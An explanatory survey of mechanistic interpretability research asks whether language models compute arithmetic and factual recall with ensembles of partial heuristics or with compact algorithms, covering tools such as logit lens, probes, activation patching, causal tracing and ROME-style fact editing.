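# Heuristic ensembles in language models: factual recall, multi-hop questions, learned world models and entity binding

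## What a heuristic ensemble is and how researchers look for one

A heuristic ensemble, or "bag of heuristics", is a set of many partial rules inside a neural network whose outputs combine to give the network's answer. Each rule, or heuristic, helps on many inputs but fails on some identifiable ones when used alone. Researchers usually contrast an ensemble with a compact procedure, such as column addition, which handles every input by repeating the same few steps.

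The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's internal numbers to work out what computation it carries out. Most of the networks studied are language models, programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts a model's numerical weights until its predictions improve, and nobody writes down the method that the finished model uses. The best-known claim to have found heuristics in these models comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

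Addition shows what "identifiable" means in the definition. A model that writes a sum from left to right must predict whether the tens will carry before it writes the hundreds digit. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that language models rely on a rule that looks ahead only one digit. The rule works fairly well for two numbers, but it can't settle 445 + 355, where the tens add up to 9 and carry only if the units do. It breaks down when there are more than two numbers to add. Anyone who knows the rule can list the sums where it fails before running the model.

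### One prompt through a transformer

The language models in these studies are transformers. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the right next word is "Italy".

The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. (In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the vectors have 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.) The model then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

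Each layer has two parts. The first, the attention heads, moves information between positions. At the last position, "of", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position so far. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, then copies over the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions. A head whose query strongly matches the key at "Colosseum" therefore brings information about the building to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Heads can't use information from later positions, so the model processes "Colosseum" without access to the words "country of".

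The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer comes next and processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, and passes them through a filter that suppresses the weak ones. Each neuron that stays active then adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this as a way of recalling facts. When the "Golden Gate Bridge" pattern is active in the input, the layer adds the pattern for "in San Francisco" to it. The layer could add "Italy" at "Colosseum" in the same way.

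After the last layer the model compares the vector at "of" with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, its logit, and a standard function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum as well. Let u be the stored vector for "Italy", e the starting vector at the last position, and o₁, o₂ and so on the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers there. Apart from a rescaling step,

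logit(Italy) = u·e + u·o₁ + u·o₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head responds to "Colosseum" by adding 3 to the logit of "Rome" and 2 to that of "Italy". Another responds to "country" by adding 3 to the logit of "Spain" and 2 to that of "Italy". Either head alone would give a wrong answer, but together they add 4 to "Italy" and only 3 each to "Rome" and "Spain".

Every transformer adds its components' outputs by design, whatever it computes, so Chughtai and colleagues require more than addition before they call a mechanism additive. Several components must independently raise the correct answer's score, they must differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum must favour the correct answer even where single components do not.

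### Reading a component, and changing it

The formula above yields the simplest tool, direct logit attribution. A researcher multiplies the output of one head or neuron by u to see how much that component directly raised or lowered the logit for "Italy". This method misses indirect effects. If an MLP layer writes "Italy" into the stream at "Colosseum" and a later head moves it to the final position, the MLP layer gets a score of zero there, although the answer may depend on it.

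The logit lens applies the model's last step to the vector from a middle layer, as if it were the final one, and lists the tokens that it favours. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and saw rough guesses improve from layer to layer, but warned that the lens shows only part of what is going on. The lens also works less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, because the same content can take a different form at different depths. If the plain logit lens doesn't show a piece of information, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

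*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to describe its own hidden vectors. The method copies a vector from one prompt into another that invites a description, then lets the model continue the text. For the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model described vectors from successive layers as Great Britain, then the Great Depression, then Alexander the Great. The method separates the vector from the rest of its original prompt, but the layers after the insertion can add information that the vector didn't contain. If a researcher substitutes the "Colosseum" vector for X in "X is in the country of" and the model continues with "Italy", the vector may have held "Italy" or only the identity of the building.

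A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's hidden vectors. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer to a sum out of 1,000 possible numbers. In Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, the probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which suggested that the answer forms in the later MLP layers. A probe can find only the properties that researchers choose to label. Worse, as Belrose and colleagues note, probes can rely on features that have nothing to do with the model's performance.

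That last problem affects every method of reading. The stream at "Colosseum" may well encode that the building is old and made of stone, and a good probe would recover both facts even if the model used neither to produce "Italy". Decoding a fact shows only that the model *could* use it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore reserve the word "representation" for features with a causal role, and they cite an experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected its output. Even a highly accurate probe could not have shown this.

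In ablation, researchers test whether a model uses a component by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measuring how much performance drops. Using the average is less disruptive, because later layers may depend on the component's usual output and a zero can impair them for reasons unrelated to the task. A large drop shows that the model needed the component in that setting, but a small one is harder to interpret because other components may be doing the same job.

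Activation patching replaces a component's output instead of removing it. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", stores the output of one head, and inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If "France" becomes more likely and "Italy" less likely, that head carries information that distinguishes the two cases. But the choice of the second prompt limits what the method can detect. Both prompts ask for a country, so a head that raises the names of countries in general would behave the same in both, and swapping its output would change nothing. Chughtai and colleagues criticize earlier work for this limitation. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", researchers had explained why models prefer "Mary" to "John" but not why they expect a name at all.

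### The arithmetic finding

Nikankin and colleagues used nearly all of these tools on prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, with Llama3-8B as the main case. Patching showed that a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce it. Many of these neurons showed a recognizable pattern when plotted against the two operands. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range, while others respond to features such as an even first operand. No single neuron identifies 158, but many neurons each raise its logit slightly. The researchers could sort 91% of the important neurons into such types. Silencing all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the matching sums by 29% on average, from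 a starting level of 95%, so the remaining neurons still got many of them right. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero when the researchers chose neurons from several types that matched a given sum.

At about the same time, other researchers reached a similar conclusion about Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. By contrast, work on binding IDs, which are internal tags that link an entity to its attributes, describes something closer to a general mechanism.

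### Three questions behind one label

Saying that a model "uses a bag of heuristics" can mean up to three things: that several components each contribute to the answer, that each component alone is wrong on identifiable inputs, and that no shorter rule exists from which all the components follow. The first claim is the easiest to find evidence for, but that evidence doesn't settle the other two.

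Write two numbers from 0 to 7 in binary, with a fours, a twos and a ones column. The sum needs an eights column whenever it reaches 8, which happens for 28 of the 64 possible pairs. Three simple gates, all working at once, catch every case:

- both fours bits are 1 (16 pairs);
- exactly one fours bit is 1, and both twos bits are 1 (8 pairs);
- exactly one fours bit is 1, exactly one twos bit is 1, and both ones bits are 1 (4 pairs).

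No pair sets off two gates, so the eights bit is simply the sum of their outputs.

Someone who opened this machine with the tools above would report an ensemble. All the gates contribute. Each is a poor test of "is the sum at least 8?" by itself, and even the best of them misses 12 of the 28 pairs. Ablate the gate that needs both ones bits, and the machine returns 0 for 1 + 7, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 and 7 + 1 while getting everything else right. Yet the intact machine never errs, and one sentence generates all its gates: a column carries if both its bits are 1, or if exactly one is 1 and the column to its right carries. Let g mean "both bits are 1", p "exactly one bit is 1" and c "this column carries", with the column's value as a subscript. Then

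c₁ = g₁,  c₂ = g₂ + p₂c₁,  c₄ = g₄ + p₄c₂

and substitution gives c₄ = g₄ + p₄g₂ + p₄p₂g₁, which is the list of gates. The same sentence would build an adder a hundred columns wide.

So a system can be both a heuristic ensemble under the definition and an exact algorithm. By contrast, if we average the outputs of two complete copies of the adder, both copies contribute, but each is always correct on its own. A table of landmarks and their countries also has many entries, but nobody could derive from a shorter rule that the Colosseum is in Italy.

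There is strong evidence that many neurons contribute to arithmetic in language models. Each is also clearly fallible alone, since a neuron that favours every number from 150 to 180 cannot distinguish 158 from 159. It is less certain whether the neurons together implement a shorter rule. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons into types they defined by eye, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories. Other researchers had earlier found periodic patterns in models that they had trained further on addition. Nikankin and colleagues treat those patterns as one part of a wider mechanism, but neurons for ranges and neurons for remainders could in principle be pieces of one systematic code for numbers, just as the gates are pieces of one carry rule. Their models also store every number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, which rules out the digit-by-digit method,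 and they acknowledge that results might differ for models that read single digits.

The model's errors are the best evidence against a hidden compact rule. Some neurons respond to most of the sums that fit their pattern but skip others for no apparent reason. The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker. An exact carry rule would not leave such gaps, though a noisy copy of one might. To distinguish a noisy rule from a heuristic ensemble, a researcher would have to predict from the components which sums will fail, as one can for the adder with a missing gate, and then check.

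## Recalling a single fact: four mechanisms that add up

Factual recall is the task of producing the one stored fact that a prompt asks for. To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy", a language model must select the country from among the things it learned about the building during training, such as its city and its age. Chughtai and colleagues studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and reported that several separate mechanisms each add partial evidence to the candidate answers' scores, instead of one fixed sequence of steps retrieving every fact.

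### Recall as a sequence of steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) had already described recall as a fixed sequence of steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 and a larger model, GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Their main method, attention knockout, blocks attention from one token position to another across a band of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.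 In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), the same kind of knockout did the most damage in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts.

By the time the last position reads the subject, the vector at the subject's final token holds a lot of information about it. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this vector and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half, and for "Iron Man" the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Zeroing the early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, so those layers seem to supply most of this information.

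Attention heads at the last position then pick out one item. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's output, read by itself, ranked the final answer first. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads weren't simply copying the top-ranked item.

For nearly a third of the prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first by itself, and MLP layers account for only some of these. The fairly compact procedure of enriching the subject, passing on the relation and extracting the attribute may therefore not explain every case. An answer can also have the highest total score across components without ranking first in any of them. To check whether this happens, researchers have to look at the wrong answers each component promotes as well as the right one.

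### Tracing a score back to the words of the prompt

Chughtai and colleagues describe each fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here the Colosseum, "is in the country of" and Italy. For each triple they define two sets, S and R, which both contain the correct attribute. S contains every attribute that at least one relation links to the subject, such as Rome, ruins and Italy for the Colosseum. R contains every attribute that the relation links to at least one subject, such as Albania, Egypt and Italy.

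The researchers wrote 106 prompts by hand, by their count, covering ten relations, though their printed breakdown adds up to 93. A prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" wouldn't do, because both "Paris" and "France" would be right. Answers with synonyms also caused trouble, and the first token had to be enough to identify the answer. These restrictions left mostly sports, countries, cities and similar categories. GPT-4 drew up the lists for S and R, and the researchers pruned them. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits, and usually it was the highest.

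When asked which country the Colosseum is in, the model ranks "Italy" first. Its next choices are "Albania", which fits only the relation, and "Rome", which fits only the subject. This suggests that the model uses two sources of evidence.

To separate the two sources, Chughtai and colleagues extended direct logit attribution. A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the earlier positions, so its effect on a logit is a sum too. Let u be the stored vector for "Italy", aₖ the head's attention weight on position k, and wₖ the vector that the head copies from there. Apart from rescaling, the head contributes

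a₁(u·w₁) + a₂(u·w₂) + a₃(u·w₃) + …

to the logit of "Italy". The terms for "The Colosseum" give the subject's share and the terms for "is in the country of" give the relation's share. If the subject's share is on average more than ten times the relation's, over all prompts with that relation, the head counts as a subject head. If the relation's share is more than ten times the subject's, it counts as a relation head. Every other head is mixed. The researchers admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary, and a head can change type from one relation to another.

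### The four mechanisms

**Subject heads** read the subject and promote things associated with it. L22H17 (head 17 in layer 22) promotes "basketball" when it reads the name of a basketball player. For David Beckham it promotes nothing strongly, and for the tennis player Roger Federer it promotes words like "court" and "serve". It reads Michael Jordan's name regardless of the question, so it promotes "basketball" even in "Michael Jordan is from the country of", which Chughtai and colleagues call a misfire.

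Other subject heads make odder mistakes. L17H17, which promotes countries and nationalities, responds to Michael Jordan with "Jordan" and "Nile", presumably because of his surname. L16H12 ranks "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish" for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Each of these heads fits the definition of a heuristic well because it helps on many prompts and misleads on others in ways that can be predicted from how it works.

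**Relation heads** read the relation and promote whatever fits it. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head ranked "territory", "countries" and "England" above "France". Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, and on average the model named the right sport as well as before. For landmarks and countries, the swap slightly narrowed the gap between the right country and the other landmark's country. The heads' specialities don't always match human categories. L13H31 matters for both sports and countries, though on a wider set of prompts it mostly promotes words for places. The researchers guess that it matters for sports because "basketball" can begin a phrase like "basketball stadium".

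**Mixed heads** attend to both the subject and the relation in the prompt. L23H22 adds 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the words "The Colosseum" and another 0.30 from the relation, and ranks "Italy" first. On the same prompt, L26H8 ranks "Rome" above "Italy", although the answer should be a country. For the Taj Mahal, it weakly promotes "Paris" and "French".

**MLP layers** at the last position behave similarly to relation heads, but their output covers a wider range of answers. On a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, their summed output favoured "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia", and "France" was not in the top 50. This analysis covered only the layers' total output, not single neurons.

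The four mechanisms contribute similar amounts. Across the dataset, subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, although this count omits several components that push the right answer down. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct contribution and measured the loss, a standard measure of prediction error. Every mechanism mattered for some relations, but not every relation depended on all four. Removing the relation heads' contribution raised the loss on country prompts from 0.51 to about 4.1, but raised it by only 11% on prompts that ask for a food's main nutrient. Removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss on sport prompts by only 17%.

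### How four wrong answers can add up to a right one

The table gives invented logits for four candidates. No mechanism ranks "Italy" first.

| Mechanism | Italy | Rome | Spain | Albania |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Sum** | **10** | **8** | **7** | **6** |

Among these four candidates, softmax gives "Italy" a probability of 83%. The errors are spread across different wrong answers instead of adding up on one. Without the relation heads, "Rome" would outscore "Italy" 8 to 7, and without the subject heads, "Italy" and "Spain" would tie at 7.

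The example meets Chughtai and colleagues' three conditions for what they call the additive motif: each mechanism raises "Italy", the mechanisms raise different competing answers, and their sum puts "Italy" first. The conditions allow a component to give the right answer alone, as L23H22 does for the Colosseum.

The researchers speculate that training produces this arrangement because a model can combine several shallow computations more easily than it can build one deep one. Small boosts for wrong answers also do little harm, because softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so a lead of a few points gives the right answer most of the probability.

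### Is the sum just an intersection?

Adding the two kinds of evidence approximates the rule of answering with whatever is true of the subject (the set S) and also fits the relation (the set R). Suppose the subject adds a to the logit of everything in S and the relation adds b to the logit of everything in R. Only candidates in both sets receive a + b. If a and b are both 3, softmax makes a candidate in both sets about 20 times as probable as a candidate in only one.

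Chughtai and colleagues illustrate additivity with an even more exact example, a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. The test adds 1 point if the number is divisible by 2, adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5, so multiples of 6, and only those, score above zero. Checking for 2 or 3 alone would accept wrong numbers, such as 4 or 9. Additivity is therefore compatible with an exact algorithm, as the three gates of the binary adder were.

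For facts, though, the overlap is not always the answer. Imagine that Anna was born in France and works in Germany, while Ben was born in Germany and works in France. Both countries belong to S for both people, and both fit "was born in the country of" and "works in the country of". Perhaps differences in strength could rescue the sum? Let A be the amount by which the name "Anna" favours France over Germany, and B the same for "Ben". Let p be the amount by which the birth relation favours France, and q the same for the work relation. Four right answers require

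A + p > 0 and A + q < 0 (Anna),
B + p < 0 and B + q > 0 (Ben).

Anna's pair implies that p is greater than q, and Ben's implies that q is greater than p, so no choice of numbers satisfies both. A model that only adds a subject score to a relation score must get at least one of the four prompts wrong.

The overlap rule is short, but it is a heuristic that fails when a subject has two different attributes of the same kind. None of the ten relations in the dataset tests this case. Two of them ask for a country, for example, but one is about landmarks and the other about people.

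A model can answer correctly about both Anna and Ben only if the relation affects what it takes from the subject before the final sum. Geva and colleagues' extraction step would do this. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that work this way, all to do with countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant. One of these heads, L17H2, reads the subject more strongly when the requested answer is a country or city.

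### What the attribution can miss

Their method may understate such interactions. It attributes a head's contribution to the position the head attends to, regardless of why it attends there. If the word "country" causes a head to attend to "Colosseum", the method attributes the whole effect to the subject, "Colosseum".

The opposite error is also possible, because the relation's words come after the subject and the vectors at those words may already contain information about it. L21H23 ranks "Italy" first from the vectors at the relation's words alone. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the earlier relation words to "The Colosseum", "Italy" dropped to 78th place. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, head L26H6 attends only to the relation's words, yet can produce "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. After a similar block, it promoted much the same sports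 regardless of the player. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that larger models probably use more sophisticated circuits and that their four mechanisms may not be universal. They found all three head types in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but studied those models only briefly.

The 30% for MLP layers counts only their direct contribution at the last position, not their enrichment of the subject, because direct attribution misses indirect effects. For some relations, those layers also have substantial indirect effects that depend on the subject. The researchers do not explain these effects.

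*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) gives the MLP layers a more decisive role. Its main case is the smallest GPT-2, tested on 225 prompts that ask for a country's capital. Attention heads copy the country's name to the last position, and a late MLP layer then turns "France" into "Paris", as if applying a function get_capital. These steps overlap even in this case, because one of the copying heads, L9H8, can also map countries to capitals by itself. The two accounts conflict over whether late MLP layers pick out the right capital or promote cities in general, but they come mostly from different models, so each could be right about the models it covers.

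### Addition and interaction in newer models

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, ran a test that doesn't rely on direct attribution, using facts that change over time. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but with 2020 it is "Juventus". In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the year affects the answer by two routes. Information about the year moves to the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers, and directly to the last position from the middle layers onwards.

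Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year so that one route, both or neither stayed open, and measured how much higher the right answer scored than the answer for another year. In three models, the separate gains from the two routes summed to within 5% of the gain with both open. In the fourth, the sum fell 7% short. Of the prompts on which at least one route helped, both helped on 73% to 82%. This is good evidence that the routes' effects add up, and it comes from changing the computation rather than observing it.

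If two footballers swapped clubs, a general preference for one club in a given year couldn't give the right answer for both, as with Anna and Ben. The models don't rely on such a preference alone. When the researchers estimated a general shift for the year from other subjects and applied it, they recovered at most about a quarter of the effect of the subject's true vector for that year, so most of the change was specific to the subject.

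The relation also changes which heads read the subject, an effect that Chughtai and colleagues had found to be rare. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose reading of the subject depended most on the relation, and removed what those heads took from the subject. This changed the model's top token for 52% to 67% of the prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with contributions of similar size. The results may differ because Niwa and colleagues used larger models, a harder task, or prompts that began with five worked examples. Their findings cover only one English sentence pattern and only facts that the models answered correctly.

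Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, offer a weaker hint in the same direction. They used the split by source token on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and trained probes to tell which of five relations a text expresses. Probes given the heads' full outputs were right about 90% of the time. Probes given only what the heads had taken from the subject's last token were right about 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The subject's share therefore carries some information about the relation, but a probe could get some of this accuracy from the type of subject alone, since only people have spouses, for example. Popovič and Färber also stress that their scores explain the probe's decisions, not the model's internal computation.

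### An ensemble with a short rule on top

The evidence supports both descriptions, at different levels. The signals combine in a simple way, and "add the evidence and take the overlap" is a fair summary of how they produce much of Pythia-2.8B's behavior on these prompts. The individual components are not simple in the same way. One could derive every gate of the adder from the carry rule, but no comparable rule yields a head that promotes basketball and no other sport, or one that promotes "Paris" for the Taj Mahal.

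Models also store facts more like entries in a table than consequences of a rule, and the tables seem to work in only one direction. A head that produces "Italy" from "Colosseum" doesn't help produce "Colosseum" from "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, where models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is", though they call their evidence indirect.

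The choice between "ensemble" and "algorithm" may be only a choice of words. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) raises a similar problem about single matrix multiplications, where the same arithmetic can be described either as combining input features or as recalling stored ones. Beckmann proposes to distinguish the two by measuring the share of an output feature's total weight that comes from its single strongest input.

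The model's errors would be a better criterion for factual recall. A pure overlap rule should fail on people like Anna and Ben and succeed elsewhere, while a collection of quirky heads should also fail wherever several heads misfire in favour of the same wrong answer. The 106 prompts can't distinguish between these predictions because the researchers kept only prompts where the model ranked the right answer first or close to first.

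## Where a fact is stored: several routes through the layers

Geva and colleagues found that most of the information a model gathers about a subject seems to come from early MLP layers. If a single layer or a short run of layers held each fact, a researcher could explain how a model knows a fact by saying where it is stored.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave the best-known argument for such addresses. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", but usually loses the answer when the researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle". They then keep the noise but restore one internal vector from the normal run. The effect of that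 vector is

P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model's middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject while processing its last token.

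They then tried to rewrite facts there. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers take as the key k the layer's neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle". They then search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

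Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

On a set of false facts called CounterFact, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine but still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics.

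Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

### A good place to edit need not be where the fact was

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, fact by fact, whether edits work best at the traced layer, as they should if tracing finds where a model stores a fact. It used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that researchers usually edit, such as in layers 16 to 20, yet editing the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, the default choice, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

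The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the last layer's failure, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. But tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact.

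Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They argue that causal tracing shows which vectors carry a fact during a run, which is a separate question from where to change the weights, but they don't reject the method. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, used it to help choose layers 3 to 10 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, but also compared the editing results of eight candidate ranges.

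### Looking for the lookup table

A successful edit also doesn't show how the original weights produce the fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron, studying how a model maps an athlete's name to baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup to MLP layers 2 to 6, which together produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

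Their simplest hypothesis described a heuristic ensemble, though they didn't call it that. For example, one neuron might respond to any combination of "Michael" or "Tim" with "Jordan" or "Duncan". It would correctly promote basketball for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but it would also fire for Tim Jordan, who may not play any sport. Each neuron would cover a different set of athletes, so the right answers would add up while the errors cancelled out. All the neurons could work in parallel, each using the name directly as input.

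Several tests counted against this hypothesis. Cutting the connections between the five layers hurt performance, so later layers were building on the results of earlier ones. The neurons that fed a later attention head directly accounted for only about 23% of the effect of combining first name and surname, by the median estimate. If the hypothesis were right, the same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were in most cases only weakly related to those that mattered for another.

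The alternative hypothesis was a two-stage process in which the early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and later layers look the code up. The strict version of this hypothesis also failed. A probe could already identify the sport from the raw name tokens half the time, compared with a third by chance, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly through the layers that were supposed to only scramble the names.

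The Google DeepMind team found one neuron in layer 5 that responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so it clearly helped, but it also fired on unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links". The team thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. Their results rule out a set of neurons that each contribute to the answer independently, but they don't rule out partial rules that build on one another.

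### Finding the layers that one fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, treated each layer as a unit and looked for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector must pass through. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they chose 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

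The example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The first operation, *lock*, takes the vector for "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copies it into every later layer at the same position. The model processes the rest of the prompt as usual but does no further processing on the name. The attribute is ready at the earliest layer where the vector can be locked and the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in this example.

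Not all the layers up to that point may be necessary. To find out, the researchers run a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" ("English"), and store its vectors. The second operation, *isolate*, then tests a candidate path, such as layers 4 and 8:

- layer 4 receives Merkel's starting vector directly;
- layer 8 receives the output of layer 4;
- the skipped layers receive the vectors for Gates.

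Any attention head that reads the name in a skipped layer therefore gets information about the wrong person. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

Llama's 32 layers have more than 4 billion possible subsets, too many to test for every prompt, so the researchers use a greedy search. At each step, it makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. From Merkel's starting vector, a jump to layer 5 fails because it produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 works. From there, the longest successful jump leads to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches layer 9 or until locking the current vector is enough to produce "German".

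To look for a second route, they repeat the search without requiring it to finish by layer 9. They also build hybrids that join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative. Each figure in the table is either an average over all prompts or a share of them.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer at which the attribute is ready | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
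| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Prompts with at least one working hybrid | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The lengths count the starting vector as a step, and layer numbers start from 0. A Llama path that ended at layer 4.61 without skipping any layers would have 6.61 steps, so the average main path skips only 0.7 of a layer. Two thirds of Llama's main paths run through the first few layers in order, skipping none. The title's term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen and the alternative paths much better than Llama's main paths.

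Retrieval still took several layers for most facts in both models. A "ready" vector is also not always enough on its own. In one test, the researchers supplied the finished vector to all the later layers but replaced the name's earlier vectors with those of the other person. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%, so in many cases other positions need information from the name before its vector is finished.

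The model also doesn't seem to need an explicit step that identifies the subject. Patchscopes could recover the subject's full name somewhere along only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, though the name may still be present in a form that Patchscopes can't decode.

### What the alternative paths show

The alternative paths show what the layers can do when researchers reroute the vectors. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may never use these deeper paths in a normal run, and that they could be useless leftovers from training. A greedy search checks very few combinations and will miss some that work, so the number of paths found is a lower bound on the number available.

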